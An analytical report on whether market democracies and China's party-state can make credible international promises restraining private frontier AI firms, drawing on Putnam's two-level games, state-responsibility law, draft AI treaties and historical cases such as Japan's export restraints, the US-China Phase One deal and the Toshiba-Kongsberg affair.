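# Whether governments can commit on behalf of private AI firms: market democracies and China's party-state compared

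## What a government needs in order to promise for its firms

If governments signed an international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), private companies would have to carry out most of it. In the United States and China, which lead the field, companies own the strongest models, employ the people who build them and hold most of the compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI). A government that promises restraint for a whole industry may want every relevant firm to observe a limit on building, releasing or selling a technology, and still fail to make them comply.

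The United States is a market democracy, where the elected government is bound by law and the leading technology firms have private owners and can oppose the government in court and in politics. China is a party-state, where the Communist Party directs the government and can also act on firms through party channels. When the two governments held talks on AI in 2026, it became a practical question which of them could better restrain its AI industry.

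Only a few companies, often called frontier labs, are involved. The American ones include OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake; Anthropic, whose investors include Amazon and Google; Google DeepMind, a unit of the listed company Alphabet; Meta, also listed; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. China has the listed companies Alibaba and Tencent, the privately held ByteDance, the Alibaba-backed start-up Moonshot, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. State-linked funds have invested in some Chinese developers, but neither government owns any of these firms outright. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international governance could focus on the five to ten biggest companies because frontier training needs such expensive hardware. More efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would undercut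 that estimate.

### Promises that a government cannot keep

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators reach a deal at Level I, and each must then win approval for it at home, at Level II. The deal can fail through voluntary defection, when a government reneges because it gains by cheating, or through involuntary defection, when a government wants to keep its word but cannot because its own side will not support the deal.

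Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic process that a deal needs, including carrying it out. If a debtor government agrees to austerity with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions withhold their cooperation, ratification has failed, however parliament voted. It would fail in the same way if a government agreed to stop a training run and the AI company refused or quietly carried on.

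His main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where President Carter made commitments on energy. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted to free US oil prices, so he could have cheated. The other leaders seem to have worried much less about that than about whether he could deliver. American negotiators had to persuade them that domestic politics limited what Carter could promise, but that he could keep the promises he made, which he did. After an earlier round of trade talks, by contrast, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to drop.

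Putnam notes that ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. A party-state such as China's has a Level II too, even if fewer people there can openly refuse. Putnam adds that outsiders often cannot tell voluntary defection from involuntary defection, which gives a government that breaks its word on purpose a reason to claim that it lost control.

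Putnam's cases mostly involve political refusal. *On compliance*, by the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993), adds another cause of broken promises, which is that the state lacks the means to keep them. It contrasts the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with treaties on air pollution. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a state can keep the test ban by controlling its own conduct. To keep a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, it must change what power stations and drivers do, which means passing a law, writing detailed regulations, and paying competent people to enforce them. Rich countries fail at this too. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably greatest.

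On this view, most non-compliance is not deliberate, and states need help and time more than punishment. Critics answer that compliance looks good largely because most treaties require little, and that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement because states have more to gain from cheating. A limit on frontier AI would require companies to give up very large expected profits, so the critics' point seems more relevant to AI, though governments would still need administrative capacity.

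### What international law asks

Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001, the conduct of private persons does not ordinarily count as conduct of the state. Article 8 makes an exception for people who in fact act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If an American lab broke an agreed training limit on its own initiative, that alone would not put the United States in breach.

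The government could still answer for what it failed to do. A wrongful act can be an omission, as the International Law Commission notes, and many obligations require due diligence, that is, reasonable steps to prevent or punish private conduct. This is a standard of effort. A state can pass a law, hire inspectors, miss one deceitful firm and arguably have met the standard, while the other side still faces the model that the firm built. Article 8 also bears unevenly on the two systems. The more closely a government directs its firms, the more of their conduct it has to answer for, so a party-state should find it harder to disown a lab. (Proving that anyone gave an order is another matter.)

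Space law is the exception. Under Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty*, states are responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and private activity requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. *Special Rules of Attribution*, a law article, explains that the general rules allow this because they do not apply where states have agreed on special rules, including rules about whose conduct counts as the state's. A similar clause in an AI treaty would prevent a state from avoiding responsibility by arguing that a private firm had acted alone. It would not make any firm comply, since a state can be responsible for a breach it could not have prevented. Its practical value would come from the licensing and supervision that each state would have to set up.

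Draft AI agreements mostly oblige each state to prevent the forbidden conduct and let it choose how. A detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Each party would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps) by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Within 120 days, it would find every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, and bring it into declared facilities. It would also stop prohibited research, create or empower a domestic agency for the purpose, and amend its laws where necessary so that penalties deter violations.

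For the United States, Scher and colleagues point to two precedents. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 after the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after ratification of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Scher and colleagues add that precedent shows a mechanism is feasible but not that it will work for AI.

The existing treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, is much looser. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), parties give effect to its broad principles through domestic law and can choose how to treat the private sector. Work on verification also tends to pay little attention to firms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement. That is a reasonable assumption for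 designing inspections, since a state can hide more than a company can, but it focuses on voluntary defection and largely leaves aside governments that cannot control their own labs. Belfield starts instead with domestic regulation and proposes that an international agency certify it. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

### Five conditions

A duty to prevent something is worth little if the state cannot prevent it. Five conditions determine whether a state can ensure that its firms show restraint.

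1. Legal authority. The government needs a power to order the restraint that will survive a challenge. For a ban on research the American position is unsettled. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, private firms included. As Scher and colleagues recount, a 1979 case might have let the Supreme Court decide whether that is constitutional, but the government dropped it as moot. A government without authority must rely on voluntary commitments, public pledges that no law obliges a company to make or keep.

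2. Knowledge of what firms do. Until recently, Belfield notes, governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them sooner. Belfield's remedies include advance notice of training runs and usage reports from data centres. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

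3. Sanctions that bite. If a firm expects to gain *G* from a breach and the state has a probability *q* of catching it, a penalty *S* deters only where *q* × *S* is greater than *G*. At even odds of detection the penalty must exceed twice the gain, which for a leading AI model could be a great deal of money. Belfield would instead deny non-compliant firms the chips they need.

4. Reach over all relevant actors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that a control regime must cover every place with enough capacity to violate the agreement. A domestic regulator has authority at home but limited reach abroad, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes. The list of relevant actors also grows. Scher and colleagues put the fall in the computation needed for a given capability at about threefold a year. After three years at that rate,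 a developer would need a twenty-seventh of the original amount.

5. Durability over time. Restraint has to outlast the people who agreed to it. Belfield's proposals built partly on a US executive order that required reports of large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies will press as well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects those with a stake in AI to work hard at satisfying whatever condition would loosen a limit, irrespective of the intent behind it.

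How demanding these conditions are depends on what the government has promised to stop. Training happens inside data centres, where an outsider may see the power draw but not the purpose, so a promise not to train depends heavily on the government knowing what its firms are doing. Release is public, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published for anyone with enough computing power to run or alter. A promise not to release also leaves a lab free to use a model internally. Chip sales leave invoices and customs records, although smuggling and remote rental can get around export controls. A government might therefore be good at stopping exports but have no power over a training run at home. Scher and colleagues want restrictions to start at training, because once a dangerous model exists the state has to control its use too.

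### One breach or several

Some limits fail if a single firm breaks them. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence requires this kind of limit, called weakest-link restraint, because they think nobody anywhere can be allowed to build it even once. They contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left it.

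When a government's promise holds only if every firm complies, it becomes less reliable as the number of firms grows. If each of *n* firms complies with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them comply with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.95, that probability is about 0.74 for six firms and 0.36 for twenty. For all twenty to comply with probability 0.95, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.997.

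Assuming that firms comply independently simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong, because firms in one country face the same statute, inspectors and court rulings. If they always complied or breached together, the chance that all comply would be 0.95 for any number of firms. If no two breaches ever coincided, it would be 0.70 for six firms and zero for twenty. Rivalry can also cause breaches to cluster, because a firm that sees a competitor cheat may do the same. Chinese firms may act in unison more than firms in market democracies do, all stopping on one signal from the party and perhaps all starting again on another.

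An aggregate limit caps a total, such as a country's emissions, and can hold despite some breaches. Suppose twenty firms of equal size are under a cap that still holds if two of them cheat. If each firm again complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the cap holds with probability of about 0.92. If the firms are very unequal, however, one giant can break the cap alone. A ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model is clearly a weakest-link limit. A limit on chip exports to a rival is closer to an aggregate one, because a few smuggled chips matter much less than a few hundred thousand.

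### Two rival expectations

China might be expected to find it easier to keep promises made for its firms, because the party can press executives directly, without waiting for a statute or a trial, and few domestic actors can openly refuse. In Putnam's terms, a leader who needs less consent has a wider range of deals that will go through at home, which lowers the risk of involuntary defection, or breaking a deal for lack of domestic approval. But officials and firms can conceal things from the centre, and the party can lift a limit overnight, just as it can impose one, possibly without foreigners noticing.

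The other expectation is that the market democracy is better placed to make such promises. Its legislature can write a promise into public law, its courts can hold companies and agencies to that law, and journalists and whistleblowers can expose a breach. Simmons's review of theories of treaty compliance describes work that ties compliance to domestic regime type and to liberal principles about the rule of law. Elected leaders may also face what *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls audience costs, the damage to their reputation from breaking their word.

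Yet companies can use the same courts against the government. Chayes and Chayes were not convinced that democracies are more law-abiding, and cited a 1972 ruling by a US appeals court that Congress may denounce treaties and the other branches can do nothing about it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to gain by it.

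The two expectations largely concern different dangers. Party control should help most against involuntary defection, and public law against voluntary defection. A foreign government has to fear both, and may not care much which one it faces. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. So Beijing might give little weight to an American claim that a private lab had acted alone.

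## Trade promises made for private firms: Japan in the 1980s and China in 2020

In trade talks, governments often promise what their companies will do, and trade statistics usually show whether the companies did it. In 1981 Japan promised to limit its carmakers' exports to the United States, and in 1986 it promised to help foreign firms sell more computer chips in Japan. In January 2020 China promised to buy far more American goods and services. Japan was a market democracy and China a party-state, so these promises allow a rough comparison of the two systems. It is rough partly because Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) steered companies by informal request in a way that American departments mostly do not.

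### The 1981 limit on car exports

In 1980 Japanese makers shipped 1.8 million cars to the United States, while American carmakers were losing money and laying off workers. The US International Trade Commission decided that December, by three votes to two, that imports were not a substantial cause of the industry's injury, so the President could not restrict them under the Trade Act of 1974. Members of Congress pressed instead for a law capping imports of Japanese cars at 1.6 million a year. To prevent this, the Japanese government announced on 1 May 1981 that it would limit shipments to 1.68 million cars in the first year, about 8 percent fewer than in 1980.

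*Restricting the Supply of Japanese Automobiles* (Matsushita and Repeta 1982) describes how MITI turned the national total into a limit for each company. MITI divided 99 percent of the total according to each maker's exports in 1979 and 1980, giving 1980 three or four times the weight of 1979. According to press reports, the remaining 1 percent, some 16,500 cars, went to Isuzu, whose largest shareholder was General Motors. MITI gave each maker its maximum in a written directive and required monthly export reports, with penalties for false ones.

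No statute expressly authorised these directives. MITI relied on administrative guidance, the Japanese term for an official request that a company is not legally bound to follow. A Tokyo court had once ruled that MITI acted unlawfully in refusing an export licence, and guidance avoided the risk of another such ruling because it left no formal act for a judge to review. But if a company looked likely to exceed its maximum, the government was prepared to put car exports under licence, and MITI would then refuse the excess.

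The presidents of Toyota and Nissan objected angrily. By one press estimate, makers earned $1,300 to $1,800 on each car they sold in America, while losing money at home. Matsushita and Repeta thought it clear that no maker would have cut exports without an assurance that its competitors would too. But if the makers had arranged this among themselves, private plaintiffs could have sued them under American antitrust law for three times the damage. Japan's ambassador therefore wrote to the US Attorney General to describe the scheme as a government order, and the Attorney General replied the same day that it would not violate antitrust law.

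The makers' protests left out that the price goes up when every seller supplies less. Suppose a maker earns a margin *m* on each car and gives up a fraction *c* of its sales. It comes out ahead if the price rises by more than *m* × *c*/(1 − *c*). Using the press estimate of the margin, a rise of about $110 to $160 a car would have been enough to offset the 8 percent cut from the 1980 level. If the limit actually reduced the makers' sales by 20 percent, as the advocacy group American Compass estimates in *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, they would have needed a rise of $325 to $450.

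Matsushita and Repeta, writing in the first year of the export restraint, doubted that prices could rise far enough. Later estimates suggest that they did. *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017) cites an estimate by Dinopoulos and Kreinin that the United States lost $2.3 billion to Japan in 1982, or about $1,360 for each car exported that year. The economist Feenstra estimated that between $2.2 billion and $7.9 billion went abroad in the mid-1980s as profit from scarcity. He also found that carmakers had switched to larger and more powerful models, because the restraint limited the number of cars but not their value.

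Profit is probably a better explanation for why the limit lasted than for why it began. Scarcity raised the makers' combined profits, but each could have earned still more by selling extra cars at the higher price, so MITI's quotas and monthly reports remained necessary. In March 1985 President Reagan announced that the United States was no longer asking for a limit. Japan raised the limit to 2.3 million cars but kept it until 1994. Atsumi attributes this to worry about new trade disputes. Makers profiting from scarcity also had little reason to oppose the limit.

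Atsumi reports that the Japanese carmakers stayed within MITI's promised export limit every year. By the late 1980s the limit constrained them little, because they had built factories in the United States and cars made there did not count as exports. In 1993 they made 1.54 million cars in the United States and shipped 1.45 million from Japan.

### The 1986 Semiconductor Arrangement

The dispute over chips concerned what Japanese companies bought as well as what they sold. In 1984 American producers had 83 percent of their home market and 55 percent of Europe's but only 11 percent of Japan's. Irwin's longer study, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, recounts that in 1983 a MITI negotiator promised in a confidential note to "encourage" the main Japanese users to buy more American chips. Irwin argues that this moral pressure did little because Japanese chipmakers and their customers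 were still organised as before.

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed the Semiconductor Arrangement. Japan agreed to stop its firms from "dumping" chips, which roughly means selling them below cost, and to help foreign producers gain a larger share of its market. *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), a secret letter reproduced by the document archive The World and Japan, gave a figure for that share. In it, Japan's government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign sales would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years. The government thought this could happen and would welcome it, but wrote that the result depended on competition, on the efforts of sellers and buyers, and on both governments. It promised to encourage purchases and to set up an organisation to help foreign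 firms sell.

People disagreed about whether this was a promise. Some American supporters read it as guaranteeing a share that the United States could enforce with trade sanctions. The Heritage Foundation, in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, replied that the agreement guaranteed no such share. The title of the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"* reflects one Japanese view of the dispute. The Heritage Foundation seems right about the wording, because a government that says it expects private buyers to do something has not committed to making them do it. But 20 percent was the only number on market access that anyone could check, so it became the test.

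MITI then had to carry out what Japan had promised, but it did not control the industry. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, notes that American negotiators had not considered implementation a major concern. MITI directed firms to cut output so that export prices would rise. It had no statutory authority to compel them, although a firm that refused might find its export licences unexpectedly delayed. To raise foreign sales in Japan, MITI surveyed companies' purchasing plans and urged them to buy more. Compliance with both measures was weak at first. Irwin suggests that the chipmakers felt MITI had abandoned them in the negotiations.

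This looks like involuntary defection, but officials in Washington could not easily tell it from stalling. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The tariffs in effect supplied a penalty that MITI lacked, and by some accounts that Irwin cites, MITI was privately pleased because they showed Japanese firms that they should follow its directives.

The two sides disagreed about how to count the foreign share. Shortly before the agreement came up for renewal in 1991, Tech Monitor, a trade publication, put the share at 13.1 percent, while Japan put it at 17.9 percent. The renewed agreement moved the deadline to the end of 1992 and described the target as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, which almost nobody had expected. Irwin credits MITI's pressure on buyers and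 a greater American presence in Japan. He finds little evidence that Japanese demand had shifted towards the kinds of chip that American firms made best.

The two parts of the arrangement affected Japanese profits very differently. Cutting output raised the price of memory chips, and Irwin cites reports that Japanese makers earned $1.2 billion in 1988 on one type alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, about 90 percent of them Japanese, and that the market-opening provisions were never fully in force. So the profitable part went ahead and the costly part dragged, although firms had resisted the output cuts too before the money came in. (MITI also failed in the 1980s to stop an illegal sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union, where the seller profited from the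 breach and nobody was publishing a count.)

American computer makers, who had to pay the high prices, formed a lobby in 1989 to oppose them, and the 1991 renewal of the arrangement dropped the price provisions. The high prices also led South Korean chipmakers, whom the arrangement did not cover, to enter the memory market sooner.

### China's purchases under Phase One

The Phase One agreement, which the United States and China signed on 15 January 2020, paused a two-year trade war. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more of the American goods and services listed in the agreement over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, for a total of $502.4 billion. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, tracked the purchases, and his *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022) put the final figure at $288.8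 billion, or 57 percent of the commitment. That was $13.6 billion less than China would have bought in two years at the 2017 rate.

| Category, in Bown's count | Share of covered US exports in 2017 | Share of the 2020–21 commitment that China bought |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 44% | 59% |
| of which cars | | 39% |
| of which aircraft, engines and parts | | 18% |
| Services | 37% | 52% |
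| Farm goods | 14% | 83% |
| Energy | about 5% | 37% |
| Total | 100% | 57% |

The pandemic explains much of the failure in services. Travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and both tourism and business travel fell by 90 percent in 2020. The pandemic is a much weaker explanation for the failure in goods, because China's total imports were flat in 2020 and its goods imports rose 31 percent in 2021. The targets were also unrealistic. The American energy industry reportedly told the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to supply the amounts in the agreement.

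Aircraft are the hardest category to interpret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China never stopped managing its trade* reports that China's buyers of Boeing aircraft are all state-owned, apart from one troubled private airline, and that purchases appear to need approval from the state planning agency. If the party-state could deliver any purchase by instruction, it should have been this one, yet purchases reached only 18 percent of the commitment. China had a good reason to buy less, because two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, the model was grounded from March 2019 until late 2020, and Boeing stopped production for a time. But the agreement gave credit for orders as well as deliveries, and Bown found no new orders made public by the end of 2021. Chinese regulators did not instruct airlines to make the changes needed for the model to fly again until December 2021, and the Biden administration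 complained that Chinese policy was holding back sales. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was caution about safety and how much was choice.

China's private importers had little reason to help meet its promise to buy American goods. Bown and Lovely (2020), in *Trump's phase one deal relies on China's state-owned enterprises*, pointed out early on that China had not agreed to remove its trade-war tariffs. American farm goods faced an average Chinese tariff of 41.5 percent, against 16.4 percent for farm goods from elsewhere. Private firms made nearly three quarters of China's import purchases, and Bown and Lovely expected state-owned firms to buy whatever the private ones would not.

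*Non-Tariff Barriers in the U.S.-China Trade War* (Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2022) used Chinese customs records to show that the American share of China's farm imports rose from 13.7 percent in 2019 to 17.2 percent in the first seven months of 2020, although tariffs had not fallen. State-owned firms' share of the farm imports from the United States dropped from 39.8 percent to 19.8 percent, about its normal level. The most likely explanation is that officials stopped obstructing private importers. The paper found no such easing for manufactured goods, and the American share of those imports kept falling.

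Chen and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in Chinese imports from the United States in 2018 and 2019 to unofficial barriers, such as new permits for pet food and pest inspections for apples and timber. Benguria and Saffie (2025), in *Beyond Tariffs*, estimate that tariffs cut American exports by 8 percent and that the role of state-owned firms cut them by a further 4 percent. Benguria and Saffie emphasise reduced buying by state firms, whereas Chen and colleagues find that the barriers spared state importers and hit private ones. On either account, Beijing was better at stopping purchases than at increasing them. A limit on AI would require firms to stop something, so the 57 percent may understate what China could deliver.

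China has kept its newer promises better where state firms can do the buying. According to the White House, China has committed to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans a year through 2028 (China Economic Review, *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit*, 2026). All 8.3 million tons that arrived through May 2026 went to companies headquartered in Beijing, which suggests state buyers (RFD News, *China Soybean Deal Splits State Private Buying*). Importers along the coast bought 26.4 million tons from Brazil and Argentina. By mid-November China was close to the soybean target but looked unlikely to meet a separate pledge to buy $17 billion in other farm goods, which Beijing had never formally confirmed (Good, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*, 2026). State companies can fill a soybean quota, but a dollar total spread over many products depends on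 many more buyers, and in this case the two governments had not published the same promise.

### How far the trade cases apply to AI

In both countries, firms did more of what their government had promised when doing so was profitable or when the government itself was the buyer. Most proposed limits on AI would cost the companies money. Higher prices can make up for lost sales, but the break-even condition for the car quota shows that the margin required rises steeply as sales fall. A firm that gives up 8 percent of its sales needs its margin to rise by about 9 percent. If it gives up half, the margin must double, and if it gives up 90 percent, the margin must rise tenfold. No price increase can compensate a firm for a complete ban on its product.

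Some milder limits might still be profitable for some AI companies. If governments froze the release of new models, the companies with the best existing ones could keep selling them, with less pressure to cut prices and perhaps less need to spend on training. Those companies might comply willingly. The freeze would keep their competitors behind them, much as MITI's formula fixed each carmaker's position by its past exports, so those competitors would have the strongest reason to cheat. A developer that gives its models away would gain nothing from higher prices. As with memory chips, high prices would also reward any supplier outside the agreement and give business customers a reason to lobby against it.

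American labs would also face the legal problem that the ambassador's letter solved for Japanese carmakers. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust suit, and the labs could not cite a foreign government's order as a defense. Even if they all wanted to coordinate, they would probably need an order or an exemption from the US government to do so safely.

Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to measure. The car agreement used the Japanese makers' own statistics, but surplus cars would have turned up in American ports, and Bown could track Phase One using American export figures. Each government could check the other's promise largely from its own side of the border. The foreign share of chip sales had to be measured inside Japan, and the two governments' figures differed by almost five percentage points. A training run also takes place inside the other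 country, and it leaves no sales to count. Limits on AI chip exports are more like the car quota because the goods cross a border, but chips are much easier to hide than cars.

Governments also had time to correct missed trade promises. Japan reached the 20 percent share about a year after the original date, following tariffs, a renegotiation and years of pressure on buyers, and foreign chipmakers still welcomed the sales. An aggregate limit on AI could survive a similar delay, but a weakest-link limit could fail permanently before the government found a penalty that worked.

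## Toshiba and Kongsberg's machine-tool sales to the Soviet Union

In 1983 and 1984 the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba Machine sent the Soviet Union eight machines for cutting ship propellers. Japan had agreed with its allies to block such sales, and Japanese law required licences for them, which Toshiba Machine obtained by lying about what the machines could do. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the first four. These export controls are a closer parallel to a limit on AI than the trade promises of the same decade are, because obeying them cost the seller money and a few deliveries were enough to defeat their purpose.

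### CoCom

The limit came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies had coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries since 1950. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. It had sixteen members by 1987, but no treaty bound them and CoCom had no power to punish them. Delegates met in Paris and agreed unanimously on secret lists of munitions, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

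A government that wanted to let a firm sell a listed item was supposed to get the consent of every other CoCom member. But each government decided for itself whether an export had to go to CoCom, and its own customs officers and police enforced the rules. In the 1970s, French firms sold metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and France never asked CoCom for approval. When an American company then applied to sell similar presses, CoCom refused because France had never admitted to the French sales. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions for fear that confronting them would break up CoCom.

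The limit for computer-controlled milling machines was two axes. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the tool or the workpiece, and a machine needs more than two to cut the twisted, curving surface of an advanced propeller blade. If a company told its government that a machine had two axes, and the government believed it, the other members would never see the application.

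### Two sales under false descriptions

Wrubel traces the Soviet interest to John Walker, an American navy man whose spy ring revealed how easily the United States could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explains that blades make noise as they pass through the uneven wake behind the hull. A computer-controlled machine can reproduce a mathematically defined blade shape without the small flaws that add to the noise. A navy can fit a new propeller to an existing submarine, whereas most other ways of quieting a submarine require a new design.

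In 1980 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, and Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine. In contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. It exported them through its usual broker, C. Itoh, and later admitted doing so to avoid raising officials' suspicions.

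In May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to MITI, Japan's trade ministry, for a licence to export what it declared was a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. This model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but no inspector at MITI questioned the application or noticed that the company later shipped a different one. Kongsberg similarly told Norway's trade ministry that its numerical controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, would run less sophisticated machines.

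Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba Corporation, hired two law firms to investigate how the machines had been disguised. They found that the sellers altered the machines to a lower specification before shipping them in 1983, and that Kongsberg employees converted them back in Leningrad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. (Nvidia later lawfully redesigned chips for China so that they actually fell within American limits.) In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, without Kongsberg, and called them drilling machines, and MITI let those through as well.

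The deception went unchallenged until a former Wako Koeki employee wrote to the authorities. MITI investigated early in 1986, but Toshiba Machine's staff lied and began destroying documents, and the ministry closed its inquiry. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst who worked on the affair, recounts that the United States raised its own intelligence with Japan in the first half of 1986 and received a denial. A senior Pentagon official returned with fuller evidence in December, but Tokyo rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, while Japan was still denying involvement. Japan reopened its inquiry only after the *Washington Times* published the story on 20 March and Congress took an interest. Police raided Toshiba Machine on 30 April.

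It is hard to say which kind of defection this was. No one has shown that MITI wanted the machines to go to Leningrad, and the company had deceived it. But the ministry then accepted the company's word over an ally's intelligence for more than a year. Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that MITI staff had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around CoCom's rules.

### The penalties

In May 1987 MITI barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with fourteen Soviet-bloc countries for one year, the longest ban Japanese law allowed. It also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) estimates that the ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million, or 12 percent of its exports. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned, although the corporation said it had known nothing about the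 sales.

The courts did much less. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two of its executives suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that they were tried only for supplying parts and software after the first sales. A three-year limit on prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out before the arrests. The law allowed a fine of up to three times the value of an illegal export, or about $51 million for the first four machines, according to papers in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). The 1984 sale, at least, was still within the limit when MITI first investigated, so MITI's readiness to believe the company probably kept prosecutors from bringing their main charge.

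Norway's limit was even shorter, at two years, and expired on 4 June 1987, the day after investigators finished their work. They had charged one of the eight people under investigation. The government closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and Kongsberg barred everyone who had worked on its sales to the Soviet bloc from future employment.

The eight machines brought in about $28 million, and the one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million in sales. If profit margins on both sets of sales were similar, the threat of a ban would have deterred the company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above roughly 28 percent. The company had reason to think the chance was lower, because MITI did not compare shipments with licences.

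Members of Congress wanted a much heavier punishment. In June 1987 the Senate voted overwhelmingly to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years, and members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Reagan administration opposed the ban, arguing that other countries might retaliate and that allies would cooperate less if the United States alone decided who had broken CoCom's rules. The White House said the real problem was weak national control systems, which allied governments had to fix (Reagan Library, 1987). A Pentagon official objected that Congress would be setting the penalty after the offence (Hirsch, *Export Control Policy*, 1987).

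Toshiba lobbied hard to soften the sanctions. It paid one law firm $4.3 million, partly for the investigation and for designing a compliance programme, and a senator put the full cost of the campaign above $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*. American companies helped too. IBM, AT&T, Xerox and Honeywell all opposed the ban, and Apple depended on Toshiba for a printer it could not buy elsewhere.

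Congress eventually settled for much weaker sanctions. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred federal agencies from buying from either group for three years, with exceptions, but banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. Federal agencies bought about $100 million a year from Toshiba, a small part of its American sales, which were estimated at between $2.3 billion and $10 billion. Exclusion from the American market was the one threat large enough to frighten the parent company, but American industry persuaded the government not to carry it out. A government that threatened to shut a foreign AI supplier out of its market would probably face similar objections from that supplier's customers.

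### How much harm the machines did

Pentagon officials estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the actual cost. Even the lowest estimate is about thirty-six times what Toshiba Machine received for all eight machines.

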